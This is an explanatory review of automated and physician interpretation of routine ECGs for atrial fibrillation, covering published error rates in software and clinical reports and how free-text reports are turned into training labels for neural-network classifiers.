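# AI interpretation of routine ECGs for atrial fibrillation: errors in labels taken from clinical reports and the role of physician review

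## Atrial fibrillation on a routine ECG and how it is read

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a common heart rhythm disorder in which the atria, the heart's two upper chambers, fire chaotically instead of contracting together. Physicians diagnose it from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A routine ECG takes about 10 seconds and records this activity from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Computer programs have suggested readings of ECGs for decades, and researchers now also train neural networks to read them. The networks learn from large collections of old ECGs, each labeled with a reading that often comes from a physician's report written during routine care. Some of those reports are wrong, and a network trained on them can learn their mistakes.

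### Why the diagnosis matters

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver and do not empty properly, so blood can sit in them and clot. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. According to the *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* (Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues, 2024), untreated AF raises stroke risk about five-fold, depending on the patient's other conditions, and one stroke in five is linked to AF. Treatment is with anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting. In trials against placebo or no treatment, warfarin and related drugs cut strokes by 64% and deaths by 26% in AF patients at raised risk. Newer anticoagulants prevent clots at least as well and cause about half as many bleeds inside the skull.

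All these drugs can cause bleeding. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) cites a rate of roughly 3 to 4 major bleeds per 100 patients per year and notes that this risk is acceptable only if the drug also prevents strokes. A patient who never had AF is exposed to the bleeding risk without that benefit.

Van Gelder and colleagues want AF documented on an ECG before anyone scores the patient's stroke risk or starts treatment, to guard against wrong diagnoses. Two points on the European score are enough for an anticoagulant to be recommended, and being 75 or older earns two points by itself. The reading of one ECG can therefore decide whether a healthy 76-year-old is recommended an anticoagulant. That age is typical of the patients in the study by Lindow and colleagues, where the 988 Swedes whose ECG software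 suggested AF or the closely related atrial flutter were 78 years old on average.

### What AF looks like in ten seconds

A normal heartbeat on an ECG starts with the P wave, a small bump that appears as the atria activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike, follows as the ventricles (the lower chambers) activate, and then a broader T wave appears as they recover. The PR interval runs from the P wave to the spike, and the RR interval from one spike to the next. In normal rhythm, called sinus rhythm after the sinus node, which sets the pace, every spike follows a P wave at a fixed interval.

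Van Gelder and colleagues define AF on the ECG by the absence of discernible, regular P waves and by RR intervals (the gaps between successive spikes) that follow no pattern. They note that the beats can be regular in AF if the electrical connection between atria and ventricles fails and the ventricles take up a slow, steady rhythm of their own. The baseline between the spikes is never flat and may show fibrillatory waves. LITFL's *Atrial Fibrillation*, a teaching page for clinicians, divides these waves into fine (under half a millimetre high on the paper) and coarse, and coarse waves can be mistaken for P waves. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) shows an ECG from a 70-year-old woman with coarse AF, which the ECG machine reported as sinus rhythm with heart block.

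In atrial flutter, a rhythm similar to AF, the atria fire fast but regularly because the impulse runs round a fixed circuit. Lindow and colleagues required regular flutter waves at 200 to 340 per minute with no flat stretch between them. Ngarmukos, Methavigul and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Thai guideline for the diagnosis and management of atrial fibrillation*, give a range of 240 to 320 for untreated patients. They use the flat stretch to distinguish flutter from atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm from a single spot in the atria that has a flat stretch between its P waves. Flutter looks most like AF when the ventricles respond to a varying share of the atrial waves, because the spikes then become irregular too.

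Confusing AF with atrial flutter matters less for the patient than for the dataset. Physicians decide on anticoagulants in much the same way for both, and Lindow and colleagues did not count a swap between them as a physician's error. The swap does count as an error for a classifier that must output AF and flutter as separate diagnoses.

A routine ECG lasts only ten seconds, so at 70 beats a minute the reader has about a dozen spikes from which to judge whether the rhythm has a pattern. The label "AF" or "not AF" describes only those ten seconds. AF often comes and goes, so a normal tracing is weak evidence that the patient will not be in AF a few days later.

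### What imitates it

Anything that makes the beats irregular or hides the P waves can be mistaken for AF. Lindow and colleagues had experts review 62 ECGs that software had wrongly labelled AF. The experts found sinus rhythm with premature atrial beats in 33 of them and premature ventricular beats in another six. A premature atrial beat comes early and is usually followed by a pause, so it disturbs two RR intervals, and two or three such beats can make a dozen beats look patternless. The early P wave is often hidden in the preceding T wave, which removes the best clue to the true rhythm.

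Sinus arrhythmia, a harmless speeding and slowing of the normal rhythm, explained five of the 62. All the P waves are present, but the spacing between beats gradually changes. Second-degree heart block explained six. In its most common form, the PR interval grows from beat to beat until one impulse is blocked, leaving a gap before the cycle restarts. Wetherell (2014), in a teaching series for the *British Journal of Cardiology*, shows an ECG that the machine had labelled "atrial fibrillation" although P waves precede the spikes and the PR interval visibly lengthens.

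False flutter has different causes. Of 27 wrong flutter calls in the Swedish material, 12 were plain sinus rhythm and 9 were other fast rhythms from above the ventricles. Movement can easily make sinus rhythm look like flutter. In one tracing, a patient's shaking left leg produced regular waves that the software took for flutter. The error was recognizable because lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms and does not involve the leg, was free of these waves. Pacemakers can also cause false flutter calls, and Kraik and colleagues show a paced rhythm that the machine labelled as flutter.

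A careful look at the P waves distinguishes most of these mimics from AF. But P waves are small, noise obscures them, and Lindow and colleagues acknowledge that several of the false AF calls in their material were hard to spot.

### Two kinds of automated reader

The older kind, diagnostic software, measures the tracing and applies rules that people wrote. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes one such program, on the market since 1980. The program finds the QRS complexes, builds a typical beat, and subtracts the QRS complexes and T waves from the recording to leave only atrial activity. It then searches for atrial waves, scores each one by how closely it resembles the others, and searches again with a lower threshold where a P wave seems to be missing.

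After that it works through a list of rhythms: pacemaker rhythm, flutter (an atrial rate of 200 to 350 in adults), rhythms from unusual sites in the atria, sinus rhythm, and rhythms from the junction between atria and ventricles. Only if none fits does it test for AF. The AF test has two branches, and either will do:

- The gap between the longest and shortest RR interval exceeds 15% of the average, the intervals show no organisation, and the program has found no regular atrial rhythm.
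- The atrial rate is above 400 per minute.

At 75 beats a minute, 15% is 0.12 seconds, which is not much. The rule for sinus arrhythmia starts at a spread of 20% but also demands a P wave at a fixed distance before the spike. So a tracing with a 25% spread can come out as harmless sinus arrhythmia if the program detects the P waves and as AF if it misses them. AF is partly a leftover category in this design, which may help to explain why premature beats with hidden P waves cause so much trouble. (The Swedish clinics used a different program, from the University of Glasgow, so the fit is only suggestive.)

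The Glasgow program follows the same steps: it filters the signal, finds the beats, measures them and applies rules. Its developers tried neural networks for AF in the 1990s. In *The University of Glasgow (Uni-G) ECG Analysis Program*, Macfarlane, Devine and Clark (2005) report that fixed rules did equally well, and that automated methods still had difficulty telling fast AF from fast sinus rhythm with frequent premature beats.

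Classifiers, the newer kind, are much larger neural networks that take in the raw signal and have no written rules for P waves or RR intervals. The network in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) takes 4,096 voltage samples from each lead and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of six diagnoses, including AF. Training starts from random settings. The procedure compares the network's output for a tracing with that tracing's label, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection, 50 times for this network. The researchers then choose a threshold, and any output above it counts as a diagnosis. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

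The two designs go wrong in different ways. An engineer can look up the 15% rule and change it, but a classifier has no such rule to edit and learns what AF is only from the labels. If the people who produced the labels regularly mistook premature beats for AF, nothing in the training procedure would correct the error.

### From tracing to label

In many hospitals an ECG becomes training material by this route:

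1. Diagnostic software, often built into the ECG machine, prints a suggested diagnosis.
2. A physician checks the suggestion and confirms, edits or deletes it. This is overreading, and GE Healthcare states that a qualified physician must always do it.
3. The hospital stores the result as a report, often in free text.
4. Later, sometimes years later, researchers run a program over the stored reports that turns each one into a label, AF or not AF. This is label extraction.
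5. They train a classifier on the tracings and the labels.

The order varies. Swedish primary care follows the list as far as the third step, with the local doctor reading the ECG after the software suggests an interpretation. The order was reversed at the Brazilian telehealth service whose ECGs were used to train the classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues. Clinics sent their tracings to a centre where a cardiologist wrote the report, and the cardiologists there did not see the software's measurements until April 2018. The training ECGs date from 2010 to 2016, and the software analysed them after the cardiologists had written their reports.

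Agreement between physician and software is better evidence of a correct reading when the physician reads the ECG before seeing the software's interpretation. A physician who reads after the software may adopt its mistake, which produces a shared error, meaning a wrong reading on which both agree. Shared errors still happen when the physician reads first, because a tracing with buried P waves is hard for everyone.

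### Measuring a reader

Five measures recur in this field, and they apply to software, classifiers and physicians alike. Sensitivity is the share of true AF tracings that the reader calls AF. Specificity is the share of tracings without AF that the reader correctly leaves uncalled. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of AF calls that are correct. The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

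F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

It reaches 1 only if both are perfect, and a low value of either reduces it. Kappa measures agreement between two readers beyond chance. If they agree on a share *p* of the tracings, and would agree on a share *c* by chance given how often each one calls AF, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

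Accuracy, the share of all readings that are right, is nearly useless here because AF is rare. In the Brazilian collection, 1.8% of ECGs had a diagnosis of AF. A reader that never reported AF would be right 98.2% of the time, but its sensitivity, F1 score and kappa would all be zero.

Among 100,000 ECGs with the same 1.8% prevalence, 1,800 show AF and 98,200 do not. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 1,620 of the AF cases and misses 180. It also wrongly reports AF on 1% of the remaining ECGs, or 982 tracings, so only 62% of its 2,602 AF calls are correct. Raising the specificity to 99.8% removes four in five of these false alarms and increases the PPV from 62% to 89%.

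| Per 100,000 ECGs, sensitivity 90% | AF found | False alarms | PPV | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% AF, specificity 99% | 1,620 | 982 | 62% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.8% AF, specificity 99.8% | 1,620 | 196 | 89% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 7% AF, specificity 99% | 6,300 | 930 | 87% | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The last row shows the first reader in a setting where AF is more common. The prevalence of about 7% comes from Lindow and colleagues' study of Swedish primary care, which counted patients with confirmed AF or flutter among all those who had an ECG. The higher prevalence alone raises the reader's PPV from 62% to 87%. A PPV from one clinic therefore cannot be applied to another without checking how common AF is in each.

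The same arithmetic applies to labels taken from clinical reports. If 1.8% of a service's ECGs show AF, and its reports identify 90% of those but wrongly mention AF in 1% of the rest, more than a third of the ECGs labelled AF would be mislabelled.

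## How often routine atrial fibrillation reports are wrong

The 90% and 1% in the last example are assumptions. To measure the real rates, experts have to reread ordinary archived ECGs. Several groups have done this since 2004 to find out how good the readings were and what happened to the patients. Their counts show roughly how many AF reports are wrong, although none of the groups set out to test labels for a classifier.

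Error counts depend heavily on which ECGs the experts reviewed. A study that includes only ECGs on which software reported AF can count false alarms, but not the AF that the software missed. Counts also depend on whether the study measured errors in the software's suggestion or in the report after a physician checked it. Training labels taken from the checked reports contain the same errors as those reports, and fewer studies have counted these.

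### False AF calls by the software

From the 15,799 ECGs recorded at 31 health centres in southern Sweden in the first half of 2016, Lindow and colleagues selected each adult's first ECG on which the Glasgow program (version 28.5.1) had mentioned AF or atrial flutter. Two experienced readers reviewed all 988 of these ECGs. A third, who specialized in catheter treatment of AF and flutter, joined them on those that looked wrong, and the three settled the rhythm by consensus. The software was wrong on 89 of the 988 ECGs (9%). It was wrong much more often when it reported flutter (27 of 80, or 34%) than when it reported AF (62 of 908, or 7%).

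An older hospital study found about twice the Swedish rate. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-read 2,298 ECGs with a software diagnosis of AF and judged 442 of them wrong (19%). The real gap between the two studies is probably wider, because the Swedish study counted each patient once, while these 2,298 ECGs came from only 1,085 patients. Many of the 1,856 correct readings must have been repeat tracings of people who really had AF, which lowers the error rate per ECG. Of the 1,085 patients, 382 (35%) had at least one false AF reading.

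Other groups had experts read every ECG in a series, regardless of the software's report. In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2012), Bae, Lee and colleagues had two cardiologists re-read 10,279 ECGs. The software had reported AF on 938 of them, and 98 of those reports (10%) were wrong. The 9.3% given in the abstract is 98 divided by the 1,057 ECGs on which the software, the cardiologists or both found AF.

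*Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners* (Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2007) used ECGs from SAFE, an English trial of screening for AF in people aged 65 or over. Of the software's 200 AF diagnoses, 21 were wrong. At Weill Cornell in New York, Poon, Okin and Kligfield checked 4,297 consecutive ECGs. The hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), described the study in a public statement, and Lindow and colleagues cite the study's positive predictive value for AF as 85%.

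| Study | Setting | Software | AF calls that were wrong | AF that the software missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | GE Marquette | 442 of 2,298 (19%) | Design cannot tell |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | University hospital | GE 12SL | 15% | 9% |
| Mant and colleagues | Screening, age 65 and over | Biolog | 21 of 200 (10%) | 36 of 215 (17%) |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | Philips | 98 of 938 (10%) | 119 of 959 (12%) |
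| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | Glasgow | 62 of 908 (7%) | Design cannot tell |

The rows differ in software, patients, counting rules and how common AF was, so the fourth column is not reliable evidence of steady progress. About 9% of the ECGs in the series of Bae and colleagues showed AF. Their counts give a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98.9%, and a program with those rates would be wrong in a larger share of its AF calls where AF is rarer.

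### AF that the software misses

In the three studies where missed AF could be counted, the software missed 9% to 17% of cases. The 17% figure, from Mant and colleagues, includes 10 tracings for which the program gave no rhythm diagnosis. Excluding those tracings lowers it to 12%. *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (2019) provides a fourth estimate, from a test of an older rule-based program, Veritas, on 1,473 randomly selected ECGs. Veritas detected 87% of the AF, but there were only 39 cases, so it missed about five.

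Missed cases are easy to overlook because correct negatives far outnumber them. In the series of Bae and colleagues, the 119 missed cases made up only 1.3% of the ECGs without a software AF call, but one in eight of all AF cases. A researcher who spot-checked 100 "not AF" labels would expect to find about one mistake and might well conclude that the labels were accurate.

Even a study that covers every ECG can miss errors if its experts do not read independently. At Weill Cornell, one cardiologist checked the software's reading and a second reviewed only the ECGs where the first disagreed with it, so nobody else saw a wrong reading that the first had accepted. The English study had a better reference standard because two cardiologists read every tracing without seeing the software's reading or each other's, and a third decided when they differed. The first two differed on AF in only seven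 of about 2,600 ECGs.

### What causes the errors

The full Swedish breakdown of the 89 false calls, grouped by what probably misled the software, looks like this:

| True rhythm | Software said AF | Software said flutter |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm with premature beats | 40 | 4 |
| Sinus arrhythmia or a pause in sinus rhythm | 7 | 1 |
| Second-degree heart block | 6 | 0 |
| Atrial pacing with premature beats | 3 | 1 |
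| Sustained fast rhythm from above the ventricles | 2 | 9 |
| Plain sinus rhythm | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 27 |

Premature beats were present in 43 of the 62 false AF calls (69%), including the three paced rhythms. Plain sinus rhythm accounted for only two of the 62 but was the largest group among the false flutter calls.

Even slight irregularity can lead the software to report AF. Lindow and colleagues reproduce one ECG with a slow sinus rhythm and a very long PR interval, in which a single premature ventricular beat was apparently enough. Poor recordings also contributed. Of the 89 misread ECGs, 9 had major signal disturbances and 27 had minor ones, but the other 53 were clean.

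Bae and colleagues found that false AF was more common at heart rates of 60 or below and with a noisy baseline. Missed AF was more common at fast rates and when the atrial waves were small, and the software usually reported it as a fast sinus rhythm or another fast rhythm from above the ventricles. The ten-second recording may partly explain the errors at slow rates, because it captures fewer beats and each early beat counts for more. Fast AF may be missed partly because the intervals are all short and differ less in absolute terms, which makes the rhythm look regular.

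In a hospital that sees many patients with pacemakers, those patients can account for a large share of the corrections to the software's readings. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that physicians at Weill Cornell had to revise 13.2% of the software's rhythm statements, and 343 patients with pacemakers accounted for almost half of those revisions. The software often failed to recognize modern pacing signals because they are very small and brief. Without these patients, the revision rate was 7.8%. Both percentages cover every kind of rhythm statement, so neither is an error rate for AF.

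### What remains after the physician's check

The Swedish doctors corrected about half of the software's wrong readings. Lindow and colleagues found the doctor's interpretation in the records for 77 of the 89 wrong readings. The doctor had accepted the software's diagnosis in 36 of these cases (47%) and corrected it in 41. In nine cases someone consulted a cardiologist, and the final diagnosis was right in all nine.

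Hospital physicians did better. In the study by Bogun and colleagues, the physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the error in 92 of 382 patients (24%). Bae and colleagues report only 17 uncorrected errors out of 217 (8%), but their count is more generous: it includes missed AF as well as false AF, and an error also counted as corrected if the software got it right on a repeat ECG. (Lindow and colleagues quote a correction rate of 85% for this study, whereas the abstract's own numbers give 92%.)

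Many errors can remain in the records even when physicians correct most of them, because the number left also depends on how many the software made. In the 2004 study, hospital physicians corrected three quarters of the errors, but 8% of all patients with a software diagnosis of AF still had an uncorrected false diagnosis. In Sweden, where doctors corrected only half of the errors, the figure was about 4%.

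The Swedish numbers also allow a rough estimate of label noise. If doctors accepted the 12 undocumented errors at the same rate as the rest, about 42 false diagnoses would remain alongside 899 correct ones, and 4.5% of the "AF or flutter" labels taken from these reports would be wrong.

That estimate assumes the doctors never deleted a correct AF diagnosis. The study cannot confirm this because it reviewed records only for patients whose software reading was wrong. *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* offers some evidence that doctors sometimes delete correct diagnoses. In that study, experts re-read 500 ECGs on which Veritas or a newer neural network had reported AF. Veritas was right on 80.2% of them, and the physicians who reviewed its readings were right on 90.0%. When Veritas was wrong, the physicians' final reading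 was right 62% of the time.

Veritas made 99 errors, and the physicians left about 38 of them uncorrected. Their final readings contained 50 errors, so the other 12 or so must be tracings that Veritas had read correctly and the physicians changed to a wrong reading. Overreading halved the number of errors, but the physicians had introduced roughly a quarter of those that remained.

### What physicians get wrong by themselves

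In all of these overreading studies, the physician could see the software's suggestion, and experiments have shown that such suggestions can bias a reader towards a wrong answer. Mant and colleagues removed that influence by printing the SAFE tracings without the software's readings. They sent the tracings in batches of about 100 to 49 general practices, where one general practitioner (GP) and one nurse marked whether each tracing showed AF or flutter.

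On the 12-lead ECGs, the GPs found 79 of 99 AF cases (80%) and wrongly reported AF on 114 of 1,355 tracings without it, so most of their AF diagnoses were wrong (PPV 41%). The nurses found 77% of the AF cases, with a PPV of 27%. Across all the types of tracing in the study, individual GPs found between 50% and 100% of the AF cases and wrongly reported AF on 0% to 44% of the tracings without it. Two GPs and two nurses outperformed the software.

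These conditions were artificial, and a GP may read the ninetieth anonymous printout less carefully than the ECG of a patient in the room. But the practices were active in research and had volunteered for an AF trial, so their staff may have been better than average at reading ECGs. The near-perfect agreement between the cardiologists suggests that someone with enough experience could read most of the tracings.

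Because the GPs and the software read independently, the study also shows how often they made the same mistake:

| Who reported AF | AF present | AF absent |
|---|---|---|
| Both GP and software | 71 | 3 |
| Software only | 12 | 7 |
| GP only | 8 | 111 |
| Neither | 8 | 1,234 |

When the GPs and the software both reported AF, they were right 71 times out of 74. This is much better than either did alone, and it is the main reason to trust agreement between two independent readers. But they shared more errors than chance would produce. The GPs missed 20 of the 99 cases and the software missed 16, so if their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about three of the same cases, but they shared eight. They also shared three false alarms, when about one would be expected. The counts are small, and a single difficult ECG can appear twice because most tracings went to two practices. Still,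 we would expect this excess if some tracings are hard for everybody.

As the "GP only" row shows, 111 of the GPs' 114 false alarms were on ECGs that the software had not called AF. The Swedish and 2004 studies started from the software's AF calls, so they would have missed errors like these. Doctors who see "sinus rhythm" printed on the tracing probably make this mistake less often, but neither study could measure how often.

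Hospital physicians tend to make a different error, confusing AF with atrial flutter. *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial flutter and atrial fibrillation from a surface electrocardiogram* (Shiyovich, Wolak and colleagues, 2010) covered 268 patients whom internal medicine wards had discharged with a diagnosis of AF or flutter. Two senior cardiologists re-read the ECGs without knowing the original reading and disagreed with it in 44 cases (16%). In 32 of these, one rhythm had been mistaken for the other. The remaining 12 patients (4.5% of the 268) had neither.

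If these diagnoses were used as labels, their error rate would depend on whether AF and flutter were combined. With a combined label, "AF or flutter", 4.5% would be wrong, about the same as in the Swedish estimate. With separate labels, 34 of the 246 AF diagnoses (14%) and 10 of the 22 flutter diagnoses would be wrong. Of the 37 patients who really had flutter, 25 would be labeled AF, so most of the flutter examples used to train a classifier would be mislabeled. Because the study began with discharge diagnoses, it too leaves out AF that the wards missed.

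### What a false report does to the patient

Twelve of the 36 Swedish patients whose doctors had accepted the software's error started an anticoagulant because of the false diagnosis. One patient received a beta-blocker and another digoxin, both drugs that slow the heart. Doctors sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore normal rhythm, usually with an electric shock. Few of the 89 had come in with symptoms that suggest AF. About half were at a scheduled routine visit, and only 3% complained of palpitations.

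Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the records of the 12 patients on anticoagulants. This is weak reassurance, because a group of 12 would have only about one major bleed every two or three years at the rate they cite, 3 to 4 per 100 patients per year. Five of the 12 later got the correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment.

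In the 2004 study, 39 of the 92 patients with an uncorrected error received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three patients were given a final diagnosis of paroxysmal AF, which tends to last because this form comes and goes, so a later normal ECG does little to refute it. Lindow and colleagues also describe how diagnoses can stay with a patient and influence later care.

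The opposite harm, a stroke in someone whose AF went unrecognized, is absent from both studies because of how they chose their patients.

### Where the rates stand now

These figures apply to particular versions of the software. The SAFE recordings date from 2001 to 2003 and the Swedish ones from 2016. This matters less for someone assembling training labels, because the archives are old too, and later improvements to the software don't correct a wrong report from 2012.

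There is less evidence for ECGs recorded today. Kraik and colleagues (2025) compared the software in a Spacelabs machine with readings by trained students, which two cardiologists then verified without seeing the software's output. Among 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints, the software made at least one error on about 39% of the ECGs. It reported a false rhythm finding on 41 (8%) and missed a real one on 33 (6%). These rhythm figures combine AF with slow and fast heart rates, premature beats and pacing, so they don't give an error rate for AF alone. The overall error rate was higher in patients aged 60 or over (46%, against 32% in younger patients), the group in which most AF occurs.

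Software seems to need less correction than it used to. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, edited 42% of the software's reports in 2011–12 and 18% in 2023 (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*). However, an edit does not prove that a report was wrong, and an unedited report may still contain errors.

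Physicians show less sign of improvement. In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 primary care physicians recognized 74% of the AF tracings and called 13% of the normal ones AF. Those results are no better than the English GPs' 80% and 8%, but smartwatch ECGs are harder to read than routine ones because they record only a single lead.

A Japanese task force wrote in its 2021 *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* that nobody had reported large, reliable figures on how often automated diagnoses are wrong. It added that error rates differ between screening centres, general hospitals and specialist heart hospitals. None of the newer studies provides such figures for AF. The Swedish result, that 7% of AF calls were wrong in 2016, is at best a starting guess for a primary care clinic today.

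## Turning free-text reports into training labels

Training a classifier requires a yes-or-no label for every tracing, but archives of routine ECGs mostly contain free-text reports. Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* that a cardiologist reading 200 to 300 reports a day, without a day off, would need 6.8 years to read the 623,566 reports in their collection. Researchers therefore use programs to extract the labels, which adds the programs' errors to those the physicians made in the reports.

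### What the program has to decide

The crudest extractor searches each report for "atrial fibrillation" and labels every hit AF. These invented reports show where that goes wrong:

| Report | Keyword search | Faithful label |
|---|---|---|
| "Atrial fibrillation, rate 110." | AF | AF |
| "Sinus rhythm. No atrial fibrillation." | AF | Not AF |
| "Irregular rhythm, possible atrial fibrillation." | AF | Unclear |
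| "Sinus rhythm. Known paroxysmal atrial fibrillation." | AF | Not AF |
| "Sinus rhythm now replaces the atrial fibrillation of 3 March." | AF | Not AF |
| "No change since 3 March." | Not AF | Depends on the earlier report |
| "Atrial fibrillation/flutter." | AF | AF, flutter or both |

After finding a mention of AF, a better extractor looks for a negation and works out which words it covers. A rule that cancels any mention of AF within three words of a "no" would misread a report such as "No P waves, atrial fibrillation", where the "no" applies only to the P waves and the patient does have AF.

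The extractor also has to tie each rhythm to a date, using words such as "known", "previous" and "now". A history of AF, or AF on an earlier tracing, does not justify labeling the current ECG as AF. A program that reads one report at a time cannot get the rhythm from "No change since 3 March", because the diagnosis is in a different report.

Hedged reports have no correct yes-or-no label, so researchers have to decide how to classify them. Huang and colleagues count "probable AF" as AF. They put "possible AF", where AF is one of several options, into a third category for a person to review. Researchers could also discard hedged reports. That makes the labels cleaner, but it removes many of the tracings that were hard to read, so the remaining ones are easier to interpret than those seen in the clinic.

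How to label the last row of the table depends on what the labels are for. Huang and colleagues merge AF and flutter because they want to study stroke, and the two rhythms carry similar clotting risks. A dataset that labels them separately needs a rule for reports of "fibrillation/flutter", and any rule will mislabel some tracings.

### The extractor behind the Brazilian dataset

Ribeiro and colleagues needed labels for six diagnoses on more than two million Brazilian ECGs, but the cardiologists had written their reports as free text. Each cardiologist kept a personal file of templates, with little standardization between them, according to Gomes's master's dissertation on the telehealth service's reporting system, *Sistema de laudos de eletrocardiograma*.

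The extractor first deletes stop words, short common words that supposedly carry no meaning. It then splits the remaining text into n-grams, runs of one, two or more neighboring words. From "fibrilação atrial" (atrial fibrillation), it gets each word and the pair. The pair is the useful one because "atrial" alone could also come from "atrial enlargement".

A lazy associative classifier then assigns the diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 2,800 samples taken from real reports. An associative classifier uses rules of the form "if these n-grams occur, then this diagnosis", and weights each rule by how often it held in the training samples. For example, if "fibrilação atrial" occurred in 200 samples and 196 of them had the label AF, the rule linking that phrase to AF would have a weight of 98%. The classifier is "lazy" because it builds rules only when it receives a new report, using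 the n-grams in that report, which helps with unusual wordings. Finally, fixed rules settle results that are ambiguous between diagnoses.

Removing stop words in the first step looks risky, because the examples Gomes gives include *sem*, Portuguese for "without". Once *sem* is removed, "sem fibrilação atrial" looks the same as a report of AF, and the classifier has to rely on other clues, such as the words for sinus rhythm. This probably did little harm, because the program processed only the conclusion of each report, where a cardiologist has little reason to list absent findings.

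To test the extractor, a cardiologist read the text of 4,557 reports and chose the matching diagnoses by hand. The extractor's F1 score against these choices was 0.993 for AF, 0.991 for slow sinus rhythm and 0.974 for fast sinus rhythm. It was much lower for right and left bundle branch block (0.849 and 0.838), two disorders of conduction in the ventricles, and lowest for first-degree heart block (0.729), in which the PR interval is too long. A good score for one diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of a good score for another. Wording may explain the gap, because cardiologists who see AF nearly always name it but may describe first-degree block as "prolonged PR interval".

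The AF score may also be based on few cases. If the 4,557 reports had the same share of AF as the whole collection, about 80 reported it, and an F1 of 0.993 would correspond to a single mistake. The true error rate could therefore easily be several times higher, though it would still be small.

This approach covered only six diagnoses. In *CODE-II*, which describes the successor to this dataset, Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025) write that the earlier labels needed several rounds of revision, and that the effort made it infeasible to cover everything the cardiologists reported.

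### Dictionaries, parsers and language models

The most transparent alternative is a dictionary that lists the labels for each diagnostic statement. For *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues collected 10,075 distinct statements, of which 4,200 came from the Montreal Heart Institute's archive of 1.45 million ECGs. Two cardiologists independently assigned each statement to one or more of 77 labels, and a third settled their disagreements. A program could then look up every statement in a report and copy its labels.

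This works because physicians and machines reuse the same phrases. A person has checked every entry, and "possible atrial fibrillation" is handled the same way each time. But one wrong entry mislabels every report that contains that statement. The two cardiologists' kappa was above 0.80 for every label, which is high, but they did not always agree on what a sentence meant.

A dictionary cannot handle phrases it does not contain, so for other hospitals, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained a small language model on 640,518 labeled paragraphs in English and French, many of them produced by shuffling and machine translation. The model can handle new wordings, but the paragraphs' labels came from the cardiologists' annotations, so it will also have learned any mistakes in them.

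McKeen, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *ECG-FM*, used a text parser to label 622,000 ECGs from two Toronto hospitals. The parser uses a knowledge graph, a map of how diagnoses relate, so that a mention of a subtype also sets the more general label. The article reports how well the network reproduces the parser's labels, but it has no figure for how well those labels match the reports. McKeen and colleagues acknowledge that composite labels lose some of what the physician wrote, and that their network reads five-second segments although each label describes ten seconds. The label for a premature beat in the first half therefore also applies to the second half. This mismatch matters less for AF, which usually lasts through the whole recording.

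Huang and colleagues applied general-purpose language models to the reports of MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection from a Boston hospital. They first used a word filter, which found 68,165 reports (11%) that mentioned AF or flutter. They labeled the other 555,401 "not AF" without further reading. Medical experts checked 200 of these and found no AF, but by itself that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or about 8,300 missed reports. It is more reassuring that a plain search for the correctly spelled terms and a search that allowed for misspellings differed on only two reports.

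Seven open-source models then labeled each of the 68,165 reports by vote. On 600 hand-labeled test reports, the label with the most votes was right 98% of the time, with about 12 mistakes. Because 86.7% of the test reports stated AF or flutter, a program that always answered "AF" would have made 80 mistakes. GPT-4o, a commercial model, made about 15 by itself, so voting gained little over one good model.

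Split votes also identify reports worth checking. When Huang and colleagues accepted only unanimous answers, accuracy rose to 99%, but 80 of the 600 reports went to a human reviewer. At that rate, about 9,100 reports in the full set would need review, which would take one cardiologist about five weeks.

Hedged wording in the reports remained the hardest problem. On 200 reports used during development, the seven models made 47 errors between them. In 17 they confused "probable" with "possible", and in 16 they made up a fact. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

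### What an extraction score measures

All of these scores measure how well labels match the text of the reports. The cardiologist who checked the Brazilian extractor saw the reports but not the tracings, so an AF label counted as correct even if the report had wrongly stated AF. Huang and colleagues say they aim to extract the reader's assessment, not to diagnose the rhythm.

Suppose 95% of 1,000 reports are right and the extractor's label matches the report 99% of the time. If report errors and extraction errors are independent, the extractor misreads about 9 or 10 of the 950 correct reports. It also misreads one or none of the 50 wrong reports, which makes the label right by luck. About 941 labels, or 94%, are right.

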